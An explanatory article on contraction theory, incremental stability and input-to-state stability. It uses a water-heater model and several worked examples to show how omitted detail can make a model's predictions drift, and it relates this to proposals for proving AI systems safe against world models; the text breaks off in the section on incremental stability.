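# Contraction, incremental stability and small-gain conditions: when fine-scale differences stay small

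## What are fine-scale differences, and when do they matter?

Contraction, incremental stability and small-gain conditions come from the theory of dynamical systems, which studies things that change over time according to fixed rules. Under these conditions, two nearly identical copies of a system stay nearly identical. Engineers care about this because every model they use leaves out some detail. For example, a flight simulator doesn't include individual air molecules, and an epidemic model doesn't include each person's bus trips. Such omissions are often harmless, but in some systems a detail too small for the model to include can grow until the real system behaves quite differently from the prediction.

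The subject matters to artificial intelligence because some proposals aim to prove that AI systems are safe. Such a proof is about a model of the world that leaves out detail, so someone also has to show that the missing detail cannot invalidate the conclusion.

### A tank of hot water

The *state* of a system is the information that, together with the outside influences on the system, or *inputs*, determines what happens next. For an electric water heater, the state is the temperature of the water at every point in the tank, and the inputs are the heater's power, the surrounding air and the water that people draw from the tap. The path the state follows over time is its *trajectory*.

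Nobody runs a water heater by tracking the temperature at every point. A *coarse model* keeps a few variables and drops the rest, and the usual one for a tank keeps a single number, the average temperature T. Buechler, Goldin and Rajagopal (2023), in *Improving the Load Flexibility of Stratified Electric Water Heaters*, write it like this:

rate of change of T = p/C + (U/C) × (T_air − T) − (v/V) × (T − T_in)

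Here p is the heater's power, C is the heat needed to warm the whole tank by one degree, and U is how easily heat leaks through the insulation. The flow from the tap is v, the tank's volume is V, and T_in is the temperature of the cold water that replaces the hot water drawn. The heater warms the water, heat leaks out through the wall, and each draw replaces hot water with cold.

Real tanks are layered, with hot water on top and cooler water below. In *Water Heater Type, Temperature Setting, Operational Conditions, and Insulation Affect Ecological Niches*, Roman, Martin and colleagues (2024) set both heating elements of a 151-litre tank to 66 °C, waited 45 hours and lowered a probe into the water. The water at the bottom was 43.2 °C. They estimated that about 13 litres were between 38 and 47 °C, the range in which *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, grows best.

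A *fine-scale difference* between two states is one that is too small for the coarse model to represent, or that lies in variables the model omits. For example, a model that tracks only average temperature omits the difference between an evenly mixed tank and a layered one if both average 60 °C. Two mixed tanks whose averages are a millionth of a degree apart also have a fine-scale difference if the thermometer reads only to a tenth of a degree.

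Sometimes the omitted detail is what matters. A rule about bacteria concerns the bottom 13 litres of the tank, and a model with one temperature cannot represent them separately, however accurate its average. Omitted detail can also affect the variables that the model keeps, and this is harder to judge. *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters* (Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) uses two temperatures, one for the upper part of the tank and one for the lower. Adding the two equations gives a rate of change for the average temperature that differs from the coarse model's in one term. Hot water leaves the tank at the temperature of the upper layer, while the coarse model has it leaving at the average temperature.

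That disagreement is called a *mismatch*, the difference between a variable's true rate of change and the rate the coarse model gives. Suppose the water at the top of the tank is 10 degrees hotter than the average and a shower draws one fortieth of the tank each minute. The true average then falls a quarter of a degree per minute faster than the model predicts. When the tap is closed, the mismatch is zero, no matter how strongly the water is layered.

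The *deviation* is the distance, in the coarse variables, between the real state and the state that the model predicts. It accumulates from the mismatch, much as an error in position accumulates from an error in speed. The two need not be similar in size, and most of what follows is about how mismatch becomes deviation.

Ignoring temperature differences within a tank can be expensive. In laboratory tests, Buechler and colleagues compared a controller that plans with one tank temperature against one that plans with three. The first cut electricity costs by 12.3 to 23.2% relative to a plain thermostat, and the second by 31.2 to 42.5%. They attribute the weaker result to mismatch between the model and the real tank. The one-temperature controller still saved money, presumably in part because it measures the tank again at every step, which leaves little time for the model to deviate from the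 tank. A safety proof requires a bound on that deviation in advance, for the whole period the proof covers.

### Proving safety with a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees of the kind that regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants. They argue that testing alone cannot supply these, since testers may miss a serious failure and conditions drift after deployment. Their proposal has three components:

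- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. In the formal version, it takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI observes and which state comes next.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of AI behaviour and world model.
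- A *verifier* is a procedure that computes or estimates that number and so shows whether the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The result may be a full proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes exact as computing time increases.

For a self-driving system, for example, the world model would cover the rest of the vehicle, other road users and the weather, and the specification would include rules of lawful driving and a ban on physically harming others.

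Interest in the approach has grown faster than its results. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came out of a conference of more than 100 participants, lists guaranteed safety by design among its research priorities, but adds that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, runs a programme along the same lines. It began with the hope that powerful AI would reach the world only through verified "gatekeepers". In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged timely international agreement on such a workflow less likely. The programme now funds tools that let AI agents produce formal models and proofs at scale, first for cybersecurity and later for systems that combine software with physical processes.

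Anyone modelling such physical systems has to decide what detail to omit. Dalrymple and colleagues think the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI operates, and they do not ask for a complete model of the world. They note that a more abstract model may be easier to verify but less accurate. They do require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", to overapproximate them conservatively, which means allowing for more than can really happen. For example, a model of the tank might give a band from 58 to 62 °C instead of a single temperature, and the verifier would then have to show that every temperature in the band is acceptable.

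The band must be wide enough that the real tank stays inside it, or the proof no longer applies, but narrow enough that the verifier can still prove something useful. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation for model error, but it does not settle how wide the band should be. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This suits a model that is usually exactly right. A coarse model of a physical system is slightly wrong nearly all the time, so ε is close to 1 and the guaranteed probability is close to zero. Choosing the width requires knowing how far these small errors carry the real state from the predicted one. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that chaotic dynamics might make an accurate enough model impossible, a dispute that belongs with the later question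 of serious harm.

### How a small mismatch adds up

Subtracting the model's equation from the real one leaves an equation for the difference between them. In its simplest form it reads:

rate of change of difference = a × difference + d

The number d is the mismatch that the omitted detail adds at every moment. The number a describes how the system changes an existing difference, shrinking it if a is negative and enlarging it if a is positive. For the tank, a is −(U/C + v/V), the coefficient of T in the coarse model. In *The predictability problem in systems with an uncertainty in the evolution law*, Boffetta, Celani and colleagues derive the same kind of equation for systems with several variables. There a becomes a matrix whose entries change as the system moves, so some differences may shrink while others grow.

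Suppose a difference starts at exactly zero, the mismatch is d = 0.000001 per second, and a difference of 1 (in any units) would be a disaster.

**With a = −0.1 per second**, the system is stable, and the difference rises at first and then levels off at d/0.1 = 0.00001, where the shrinking cancels the push. It comes within one per cent of that limit in about 46 seconds and never exceeds it.

**With a = 0**, the marginal case, the dynamics neither shrink nor enlarge the difference, so the mismatch accumulates. The difference reaches 0.086 after a day (86,400 seconds) and 1 after eleven and a half days. This steady growth depends on the mismatch always having the same sign, since a mismatch that kept changing sign would partly cancel itself.

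**With a = +0.1 per second**, the difference grows faster as it gets larger. It follows 0.00001 × (e^(0.1t) − 1), where t is the time in seconds, and reaches 1 after about 115 seconds. Small differences in a chaotic system grow like this until the two trajectories are as far apart as two typical states of the system. By then, the prediction is useless.

All three calculations use the same mismatch, d, but reducing it helps more in some cases than in others. Suppose extensive modelling work cuts d to a thousandth of its former size. In the stable case, the ceiling also falls to a thousandth. In the marginal case, the time to disaster grows from eleven and a half days to almost 32 years. In the chaotic case, it grows from 115 seconds to 184.

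A stable system can still have a large deviation if the mismatch is large. During the shower described earlier, ignoring heat loss through the wall, a is −1/40 per minute and d is a quarter of a degree per minute, so the ceiling on the deviation is 10 degrees. If the gap between the top and the average stayed the same, the model would be off by about 2.2 degrees after a ten-minute shower.

A system can also move from one case to another. The tank is stable because water flows through it and heat leaks out of it, and both processes reduce any difference in average temperature. If the tap were closed and the insulation were perfect, a would be zero, and even a slight error in the heater's assumed power would build up for as long as the heater ran.

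### One-off differences and persistent ones

So far the difference has started at zero and come entirely from the mismatch. But a perfect model can also start from a slightly wrong state, for instance because the thermometer was off. Boffetta and colleagues call the problem predictability "of the first kind" when the error lies in the initial state, and "of the second kind" when it lies in the equations. Omitted detail can cause both kinds of error. The layering in the tank when the model starts is a one-off difference in the state, and its effect on the outgoing water is a mismatch that lasts as long as the tap runs and the layers persist.

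In a stable system, the effect of a one-off difference, such as an error in the starting measurement, fades over time. A lasting difference, such as an error in the model, can leave a permanent offset. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) gives a bound that shows this for contracting systems, in which any two trajectories under the same inputs approach each other at least exponentially fast. The bound has two parts. The first is the initial distance multiplied by a factor that decays towards zero. The second comes from a lasting difference in the inputs and grows to a ceiling proportional to the size of that difference divided by the rate of contraction.

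In the marginal case, an initial difference of 0.00001 stays at 0.00001 indefinitely, which is harmless if a difference that small is harmless. A persistent mismatch, however, can make the difference grow without limit.

In a chaotic system the distinction almost disappears. With a = +0.1, a mismatch of 0.000001 per second soon has the same effect as an initial difference of 0.00001, so an initial difference of that size with no mismatch also reaches 1 in about 115 seconds. Boffetta and colleagues describe the same pattern in chaotic systems generally, with the error in the equations dominating only at the very beginning and the difference then growing as though the starting point had been slightly wrong. Measuring the initial state more precisely therefore helps little once the error in the model is the larger of the two.

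Researchers who build world models have so far reported more about d than about a. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to recent work in which an AI agent learns a world model whose abstraction error, the error that comes from simplifying, can be measured. This error corresponds to the mismatch, d. Measuring it is not enough to predict whether the resulting difference will never exceed 0.00001 or will lead to disaster within two minutes. That also depends on which of the three cases the real system falls under, and the rest of the subject is largely about how to find out.

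## What makes two trajectories converge?

With one variable, the sign of a determines whether a difference shrinks or grows. With several variables, a becomes a matrix, and a single sign no longer determines this. Contraction theory therefore uses the fastest growth rate of any small difference at any state the system can reach. If that rate is negative, every pair of trajectories under the same inputs converges exponentially.

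### The condition and its proof

Write the system as

rate of change of x = f(t, x)

where x is the list of all the state variables and f gives their rates of change. The time t appears in f because the inputs may vary. Now run two copies of the system, x and y, with the same inputs. The system contracts at rate c > 0, in ordinary distance, if at all times and for every pair of states

(x − y) · (f(t, x) − f(t, y)) ≤ −c |x − y|²

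The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and |x − y| is the straight-line distance between the states. The left side is negative when the copies are moving towards each other. This is a *one-sided Lipschitz condition*. It limits only how fast the two copies can separate, so its constant can be negative, whereas an ordinary Lipschitz condition limits how fast they can move relative to each other in any direction.

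For the coarse model of the water heater, the left side is exactly −(U/C + v/V)(x − y)². The tap may be closed at any moment, so the rate that holds at all times is c = U/C, the rate at which heat leaks through the wall.

The exponential bound follows in a few lines:

1. Let D = |x − y|². Its rate of change is 2(x − y) · (f(t, x) − f(t, y)), which by the condition is at most −2cD.
2. Multiply D by e^(2ct). The rate of change of this product is e^(2ct) times (rate of change of D + 2cD), which is never positive.
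3. The product therefore never exceeds its starting value, so D(t) ≤ e^(−2ct) D(0).
4. Taking square roots gives |x(t) − y(t)| ≤ e^(−ct) |x(0) − y(0)|.

A persistent mismatch would add a term to the first line, which is where the ceiling described earlier comes from.

An equivalent test checks one state at a time instead of every pair. It uses the *Jacobian* J, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the change in the rate of variable i per unit change in variable j. For two states a tiny step e apart, f(t, x) − f(t, y) is Je, so the condition becomes e · (Je) ≤ −c|e|². This holds for every e when the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is at most −c. Jᵀ is J flipped across its diagonal, and an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it preserves.

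The test also covers states x and y that are far apart, because we can divide the straight line between them into tiny steps, apply the test at each step and add up the results. The whole line has to stay inside the region where the test holds, so that region must be *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Straight-line distance is only one option. A *norm* is any consistent way of assigning a length to a difference, such as the sum of the differences in each variable or the largest of them. For a general norm, the *logarithmic norm* μ(J) takes the place of the eigenvalue:

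μ(J) = limit of (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero

The matrix I + hJ describes how a tiny difference changes over a very short time h, and its norm, written with double bars, is the largest factor by which it can stretch one. So μ(J) is the fastest rate at which any tiny difference can grow at that state, and contraction at rate c means μ(J) ≤ −c everywhere. Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability*, proved that the test on pairs and the test on the Jacobian are equivalent in any norm. They also extended the test on pairs to systems whose f has kinks and therefore no Jacobian at some points.

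### Growth before decay

Whether a system passes these tests can depend entirely on the choice of norm. Consider

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + 100·x₂

rate of change of x₂ = −2·x₂

Each variable decays on its own, but x₂ feeds strongly into x₁. The equations are linear, so the difference between two trajectories also obeys them. Suppose two trajectories start with the same x₁ but differ by 1 in x₂. After time t they differ by e^(−2t) in x₂ and by 100(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)) in x₁. The difference in x₁ peaks at 25 when t ≈ 0.69 and falls back below 1 only at t ≈ 4.6.

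In straight-line distance the system fails the test badly, since the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is about 48.5. But the units of x₂ are arbitrary, and nothing obliges us to count a unit of x₂ the same as a unit of x₁. Count it 200 times as much by setting z = 200·x₂, and the equations become

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + 0.5·z

rate of change of z = −2·z

Distance can also be measured by the larger of the two differences, the *maximum norm*. Aminzare and Sontag's *Contraction methods for nonlinear systems* gives its logarithmic norm as the largest row total of the matrix, where a row's total is its diagonal entry plus the absolute values of its other entries. Here the totals are −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and −2, so the system contracts at rate 0.5, and no difference grows in the weighted norm, even briefly.

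The growth reappears on the way back to ordinary units. The weighted distance is never smaller than the ordinary one (the larger of the differences in x₁ and x₂) and never more than 200 times as large. So

difference at time t ≤ 200 × e^(−0.5t) × initial difference

The factor 200 is the *overshoot constant*. The bound is loose, since the true worst case is a factor of about 25.5, reached when the initial differences in the two variables are equal. A larger weight guarantees a faster rate but raises the overshoot constant. Any weight w above 100 guarantees a rate of 1 − 100/w with an overshoot constant of w, so w = 101 gives a rate of about 0.01 and w = 1,000 gives a rate of 0.9. A skewed norm gives a faster rate with a smaller constant than w = 1,000 does. The combination x₁ + 100·x₂ decays at rate exactly 1, and taking the larger of |x₁ + 100·x₂| and |101·x₂| as the norm proves contraction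 at rate 1 with an overshoot constant of 201.

The overshoot matters when deciding what to leave out of a model. A difference of 0.01 in x₂ can move x₁ by a quarter of a unit, so it isn't safe to drop x₂ just because differences in it never exceed 0.01. But the amplification factor is fixed, so an initial difference a thousand times smaller has a peak a thousand times smaller.

### Transient growth in fluids

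Both eigenvalues of J in this example are negative, −1 and −2, so every difference eventually dies away. The temporary growth occurs because their eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (−100, 1), are nearly parallel. A difference of (0, 1) is the sum of 100 × (1, 0) and (−100, 1). The x₁ components of these two terms cancel at the start, but the second term decays faster, so x₁ rises at first.

In fluid mechanics, engineers had long predicted turbulence by looking for a growing eigenvector, a pattern of disturbance that keeps its shape while it grows exponentially. For flow between two fixed parallel plates, this method predicts instability once the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity, reaches 5,772, but in the laboratory turbulence appears at about 1,000. For fluid between plates that slide past each other, the method predicts stability at every Reynolds number, but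 experimenters see turbulence from about 350.

*Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues, 1993) traced the discrepancy to transient growth. A weak vortex aligned with the flow carries fast fluid into slow regions and slow fluid into fast ones, creating long streaks that move much faster or slower than the fluid around them. The vortex corresponds to x₂ and the streak to x₁. In the paper's equations, which are linear approximations for small disturbances, a disturbance can grow about 100,000-fold even though every eigenvector decays.

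That figure is for a continuous disturbance. A one-off disturbance grows by a factor roughly proportional to the Reynolds number, over a time also proportional to it, before viscosity stops the growth. Under steady forcing, the growth factor and the duration multiply, so the amplification rises with the square of the Reynolds number. Linear growth of this kind cannot produce turbulence by itself, but it can make a disturbance large enough for the nonlinear terms to dominate. Trefethen (1999) extended the analysis to flow through a round pipe.

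Strong transient growth also makes stability fragile. Trefethen and colleagues found that at a Reynolds number of 5,000, where flow between fixed plates is still stable by the eigenvalue test, a change of about one part in 100,000 to the equations can make it unstable. Such a change turns streaks back into vortices, closing a feedback loop. Likewise, in the two-variable example, adding a term ε·x₁ to the rate of change of x₂ makes the system unstable as soon as ε exceeds 0.02. If a coarse model leaves out a coupling of that size, proving that the model contracts does not show that the real system does.

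### Distances that change with the state

A fixed set of weights works for the example above, but in some systems the right weighting depends on where the system is. Take a population that grows towards a limit of 1:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)

Two populations start at 0.01 and 0.02. The gap between them widens to about 0.17 before it closes, because both grow almost exponentially at first, but their ratio falls steadily from 2 towards 1. Measuring distance by ratios weights a small difference by 1/x, so the same gap counts a hundred times more at x = 0.01 than at x = 1. In the variable ln x, the Jacobian is −x. On the range from 0.01 to 1, trajectories therefore converge at a rate of at least 0.01, with an overshoot constant of 100.

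The 1998 paper by Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine that brought contraction to the attention of control engineers allows this in general. It gives each tiny difference δx a squared length δxᵀ M(x, t) δx, where the matrix M, the *contraction metric*, can vary with the state and with time. The condition for contraction at rate c is

JᵀM + MJ + (rate of change of M along the trajectory) ≤ −2cM

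where ≤ means that the right side minus the left never gives a tiny difference a negative squared length. To compare two states that are far apart, draw a straight line between them and let the system carry every point of the line forward. The line becomes a curve, each tiny piece of it shrinks at rate c when measured with M, and so the whole curve does. The distance between its endpoints cannot exceed its length.

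In *A Tutorial on Incremental Stability Analysis using Contraction Theory* (2010), Jouffroy and Fossen used this argument to calculate the overshoot constant. If M always maps a unit difference to a length between σ_min and σ_max, the constant is σ_max/σ_min. They also state that, conversely, if the distance between any two trajectories stays below some constant times e^(−λt) times its initial value, the system contracts in some metric. An initial overshoot is therefore not evidence against contraction, since the system may contract in a different metric. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine note in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) that deriving a suitable metric by hand is hard for general nonlinear systems, and engineers often search for one numerically.

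The matrix M cannot describe some useful distances, such as the maximum norm, which is not the square root of a quadratic formula. *A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis* (Forni and Sepulchre, 2012) covers both kinds of distance in one theory. A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity, somewhat like energy, whose decrease along every trajectory proves that the system settles. The paper applies this idea to tiny differences, using a *Finsler-Lyapunov function* V(x, δx) that measures the size of a small difference δx at the state x. Adding up the corresponding lengths along a path gives a distance between states that are far apart. If V never increases, differences stay bounded. If V decreases at a rate proportional to itself, differences shrink exponentially. If it decreases more slowly, trajectories still converge, but without a fixed rate. The paper also treats systems in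 which differences shrink in some directions but persist in others, for example because a symmetry prevents them from shrinking.

### An idea with several inventors

Contraction theory is rooted in Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem. If a map multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor below 1, and the space has no gaps, exactly one point stays where it is. In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues trace the field from Banach's theorem through Nikolai Krasovskii and Boris Demidovich to Lohmiller and Slotine. Krasovskii used the Jacobian to prove that a resting state is stable, and Tsukamoto and colleagues describe contraction theory as a generalisation of his theorem to pairs of trajectories. Demidovich's condition is the metric inequality above with a constant M.

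Others reached similar results, some of them earlier. Jouffroy, in *Some ancestors of contraction analysis*, found most of the theory's results in a 1949 paper by D. C. Lewis, who already measured distances with the general lengths that Forni and Sepulchre later used. George Seifert published related results in 1958 and then a note acknowledging Lewis's priority. Zdzisław Opial, working in Poland, apparently missed both the paper and the note. In numerical analysis, Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced the logarithmic norm in the late 1950s to study how errors build up when a computer solves differential equations step by step.

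*A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties* (Angeli, 2002) defines a form of incremental stability that does not require exponential convergence. The distance between any two trajectories must stay below a bound that depends only on their initial distance and the elapsed time, and this bound must fall to zero as time passes. A system with rate of change −x³ meets this definition, but its trajectories converge ever more slowly near zero, so it does not contract at any fixed rate.

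### Stable resting states and negative eigenvalues

Trajectories can all end up at the same place without steadily approaching one another along the way. Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller (2013), in *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability*, give a simple example. Let x move towards zero at speed 1 when it is more than 1 away, and at a speed equal to its distance from zero when it is closer. Every trajectory converges to zero. But two copies that start at 100 and 101 travel at the same speed and stay exactly 1 apart for 99 units of time, as they would in the marginal case.

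Two trajectories can also move apart before they converge. Jouffroy and Fossen simulated a two-variable system that a one-line energy argument proves stable, using the starting points (−20, 10) and (10, 20). The distance between the two trajectories rose before it fell. The energy argument compares each trajectory with the resting state, not with another trajectory. Someone using a model to predict the real system needs the comparison between trajectories, unless both are already close to rest.

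Negative eigenvalues of the Jacobian guarantee contraction in a linear system with constant coefficients because, as Aminzare and Sontag explain, some weighted straight-line distance then always shrinks. But they may not be enough when the Jacobian changes. Suppose a system alternates every 0.69 time units between the two-variable example, in which x₂ feeds into x₁, and its mirror image, in which x₁ feeds into x₂. The eigenvalues are always −1 and −2, yet a difference of 1 in x₂ becomes a difference of 25 in x₁ by the first switch and 625 in x₂ by the second, and keeps growing without limit. Each version of the system contracts in its own norm, one weighting x₂ heavily and the other x₁. Contraction of the combined system would require a single metric in which both versions contract, or a time-varying metric whose changes the proof takes into account.

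The same failure can occur in a system that never switches. Rüffer and colleagues use a spiral in which the distance r from the centre shrinks at rate 1 while the system turns at angular speed r². A version that follows this rule over the whole plane has eigenvalues with real part −1 at every point. (The real part governs growth or decay, and the imaginary part describes rotation.) Two copies that start on the same ray, at distances 100 and 100.05 from the centre, are about 121 apart after half a unit of time, because the outer one has turned about half a circle further. If they start at distances 1,000 and 1,000.005, the initial gap is a tenth as large but grows to about 1,213 in the same time, so no single overshoot constant works for the whole plane.

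The spiral can do this only in an unbounded region. Rüffer and colleagues proved that if a system stays in a closed, bounded region and all its trajectories converge uniformly to one of them, then the trajectories also converge to one another in Angeli's sense. The spiral is therefore incrementally stable when confined to a disc, although in a large disc the distance between trajectories can still grow enormously before it shrinks. For a physical system with known limits, the useful questions are how large that growth can be and how soon it ends.

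### One resting state

A contracting system can have at most one resting state under constant input. If it had two, a copy of the system started at each would stay there, and the distance between the copies would never change. But contraction requires that distance to shrink.

Banach's theorem shows that a resting state also exists. If the system contracts over its whole state space at rate c, then running it for a time T shrinks every distance, measured in the contraction metric, by a factor of at least e^(cT), so by the theorem exactly one state returns to itself after time T. With constant input, this holds for every T, however short, so that state is at rest. Aminzare and Sontag use the same argument to show that if the input repeats with period T, exactly one trajectory repeats, and all the others approach it.

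A contracting system is guaranteed to settle into a steady state or a repeating cycle only if its input is constant or repeating. Rüffer and colleagues consider the system dx/dt = t − x. The gap between any two of its trajectories shrinks exponentially at rate 1, but every trajectory goes to infinity. So contraction keeps trajectories close to one another without ensuring that they stay within safe limits.

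Changing a constant input moves the resting state. Bullo and colleagues show that if changing the input by one unit alters the system's rate of change by at most ℓ, the resting state shifts by at most ℓ/c, where c is the contraction rate. The long-run behaviour of a rapidly contracting system therefore responds weakly to changes in its constant inputs.

Requiring all trajectories under the same input to converge rules out many useful devices. A light switch must stay on or off after it is released, and a bit of computer memory must hold its value, so each needs at least two resting states under the same input. The requirement also rules out a clock that keeps its own rhythm, because two such clocks set a minute apart stay a minute apart.

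Systems like these may still contract within part of their range. Consider

rate of change of x = x − x³

The system dx/dt = x − x³ has resting states at −1, 0 and 1. Where x is at least 0.7, the Jacobian 1 − 3x² is at most −0.47 and no trajectory leaves the range, so any two trajectories that start there converge. The same is true where x is at most −0.7. The proof doesn't cover the two ranges combined, even though the Jacobian is at most −0.47 in both, because it requires a convex region. Copies of the system that start at −0.7 and 0.7 move from 1.4 apart to 2 apart, and the straight line between them passes through the region around zero where differences grow. Two copies that start a millionth of a unit either side of zero also end up 2 apart.

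One weaker property that permits several resting states is *k-contraction*, which requires k-dimensional volumes to shrink instead of distances. With k = 2, for example, a small patch of nearby states must lose area over time, though it may grow longer as it becomes thinner. According to Matveev and Pogromsky's *Contraction theory* (2026), such a system has no lasting oscillations, and every trajectory eventually settles near some resting state. They also extend the theory to fractional dimensions, so that it can describe a system that moves from one whole number k to the next as its parameters drift. However, shrinking areas do not bound the distance between two trajectories, so an omitted detail can still determine which resting state the real system ends up in.

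## How far can the true state drift when unmodelled detail keeps pushing it?

The convergence results so far compare two copies of the same system. The real system differs from the model because the omitted detail adds a mismatch at every moment. If the model contracts, its dynamics pull the real and predicted states together while the mismatch pushes them apart, and the deviation stops growing when the two effects balance.

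### The bound for a contracting model

Let y be the state that the model predicts and x the real values of the same variables:

rate of change of y = f(t, y)

rate of change of x = f(t, x) + d

The model contracts at rate c in ordinary distance. The mismatch d can vary in any way, provided its length never exceeds δ. D is the deviation |x − y|.

1. The rate of change of D² is 2(x − y) · (f(t, x) − f(t, y)) + 2(x − y) · d.
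2. Contraction keeps the first term at or below −2cD². The second is at most 2Dδ, which it reaches when the mismatch points directly away from the predicted state.
3. The rate of change of D² also equals 2D times the rate of change of D. Dividing by 2D gives: rate of change of D ≤ −cD + δ.
4. D therefore grows no faster than the solution of that relation with an equals sign, so D(t) ≤ e^(−ct) D(0) + (δ/c)(1 − e^(−ct)).

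The effect of the initial difference fades, leaving a difference of at most δ/c, the mismatch divided by the contraction rate. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove the same result for contraction metrics that vary with the state and time. In ordinary units, the initial-difference term and δ/c are then both multiplied by the overshoot constant.

The bound combines the largest mismatch with the slowest contraction, even if the two never occur together. In the water tank, the mismatch appears only while someone draws water, but the contraction rate that holds at all times comes from the slow heat leak through the wall. If that rate is 1/3,000 per minute, the bound for the shower described earlier is 750 degrees, which is too large to be useful. The rate during the shower gives a bound of 10 degrees.

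A related bound covers models that assume a fast variable is always at rest, such as one that treats a thermometer's reading as the water temperature although the thermometer takes time to respond. Bullo and colleagues consider a system that contracts at rate c and whose input changes by at most r per unit of time. If a unit change in the input alters the system's rate of change by at most ℓ, the resting state moves at a speed of at most ℓr/c. This movement acts like a mismatch, so dividing by c again gives the largest long-run lag, ℓr/c². If the thermometer closes its gap to the water at a rate of 0.1 per second, c and ℓ are both 0.1. In water that warms by 0.02 °C per second, its reading settles at 0.2 °C too low.

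### When the bound is too pessimistic

Take the two-variable example again, with a mismatch of up to 0.01 in each equation:

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + 100·x₂ + d₁

rate of change of x₂ = −2·x₂ + d₂

The model leaves out d₁ and d₂. Weighting x₂ 200 times as heavily as x₁ gave a contraction rate of 0.5 and an overshoot constant of 200, so x₁ deviates by at most 200 × 0.01/0.5 = 4.

The true worst case is 0.51. A constant mismatch of 0.01 in the second equation shifts x₂ by 0.01/2 = 0.005. That adds 0.5 to the rate of change of x₁, and d₁ adds another 0.01. Since x₁ decays at rate 1, it ends up 0.51 away from the model's prediction.

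The bound is nearly eight times too large because it uses one mismatch and one rate for the whole system. In the weighted distance, a mismatch of 0.01 in x₂ counts as 2, and the bound allows for a push of 2 on x₁ as well, although d₁ is only 0.01. It also uses the rate 0.5 for both variables, although x₂ on its own contracts at rate 2. Changing the weight from 200 doesn't lower the bound. The skewed norm from the previous section, with rate 1 and an overshoot constant of 201, lowers it to 2.01.

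Bounding the variables one at a time removes the gap. Tsukamoto and colleagues give a theorem for systems in which one contracting part drives another without being affected in return. It bounds the deviation in the driving part, then treats that deviation as extra mismatch in the driven part. For this example, the bound is (0.01 + 100 × 0.005)/1 = 0.51, which equals the worst case. If x₁ also affected x₂, each variable's deviation could add to the other's, and this calculation would no longer be enough.

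### Only the model has to contract

The derivation uses the mismatch only through its size. It never compares the mismatch at one state with the mismatch at another, so the real system doesn't have to contract. Consider

rate of change of x = −x + h·sin(x/h²)

and let the coarse model be the same equation without the sine term, which contracts at rate 1. The omitted term is a ripple of height h, so a model that starts in the right state is never off by more than h.

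The ripple is low but very steep. With h = 0.01, the slope of the right-hand side ranges from −101 to 99, and the real system has 63 resting states, all within 0.01 of zero. Two copies that start a billionth apart on either side of zero come to rest about 0.0006 apart, so their difference grows more than 600,000-fold, but both stay within 0.01 of the model's prediction. Lowering the ripple makes the model more accurate, even though it also makes the slopes steeper.

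The omitted variables can also be chaotic. Let z be one of the variables in the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection and a standard example of chaos, and suppose that

rate of change of x = −x + 0.01·z/(1 + |z|)

The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so if a model omits z but starts with the right x, its error in x never exceeds 0.01. This holds even though nobody could predict z far ahead.

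In both examples the limit on the mismatch holds in every state. *Stability and stabilization* has an example where it does not. *Stability and stabilization* considers the equation

rate of change of x = −x + (x² + 1)u

Suppose the true state follows x' = −x + u(1 + x²) and the model omits the term with u, leaving an equation that contracts at rate 1. If u is constant at 0.1, the mismatch is only 0.1 when x is zero, and a system that starts there settles at about 0.101. But the mismatch grows with the square of x, and a system that starts above 9.9 goes to infinity in finite time. If u is constant at 1, this happens from every starting point, and takes about 2.4 units of time from zero. A proof based on the mismatch near zero would therefore have to show separately that the true state stays near zero. Mismatch often grows with the state because the kept variables affect the omitted ones,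 which then affect the kept ones in turn. Small-gain conditions apply to this case.

### Input-to-state stability

The example also shows that a system can be stable without an input and still be unable to withstand a small one. *Input-to-state stability*, or ISS, rules this out. Eduardo Sontag introduced it in 1989. For a system that rests at zero when there is no input, it requires that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest size of u)

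for every starting state and every input u of limited size. The symbols β and γ stand for *comparison functions*, which have a required general shape but no fixed formula. The function β gives the remaining effect of the starting state. It is zero if the system starts at rest, increases with the initial distance from rest, and falls to zero as time passes. The function γ is the *gain*. It is zero for zero input and increases with the size of the input.

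An ISS system with small inputs therefore ends up close to rest, wherever it starts. The definition is less useful when an input has rare, very large peaks but a small total effect. For such inputs, *Stability and stabilization* describes a weaker property, integral ISS, which limits the state according to an accumulated total of the input instead of its peak.

*Incremental ISS* makes the same demand of the distance between any two trajectories, x with input u and y with input v:

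|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − y(0)|, t) + γ(largest size of u − v)

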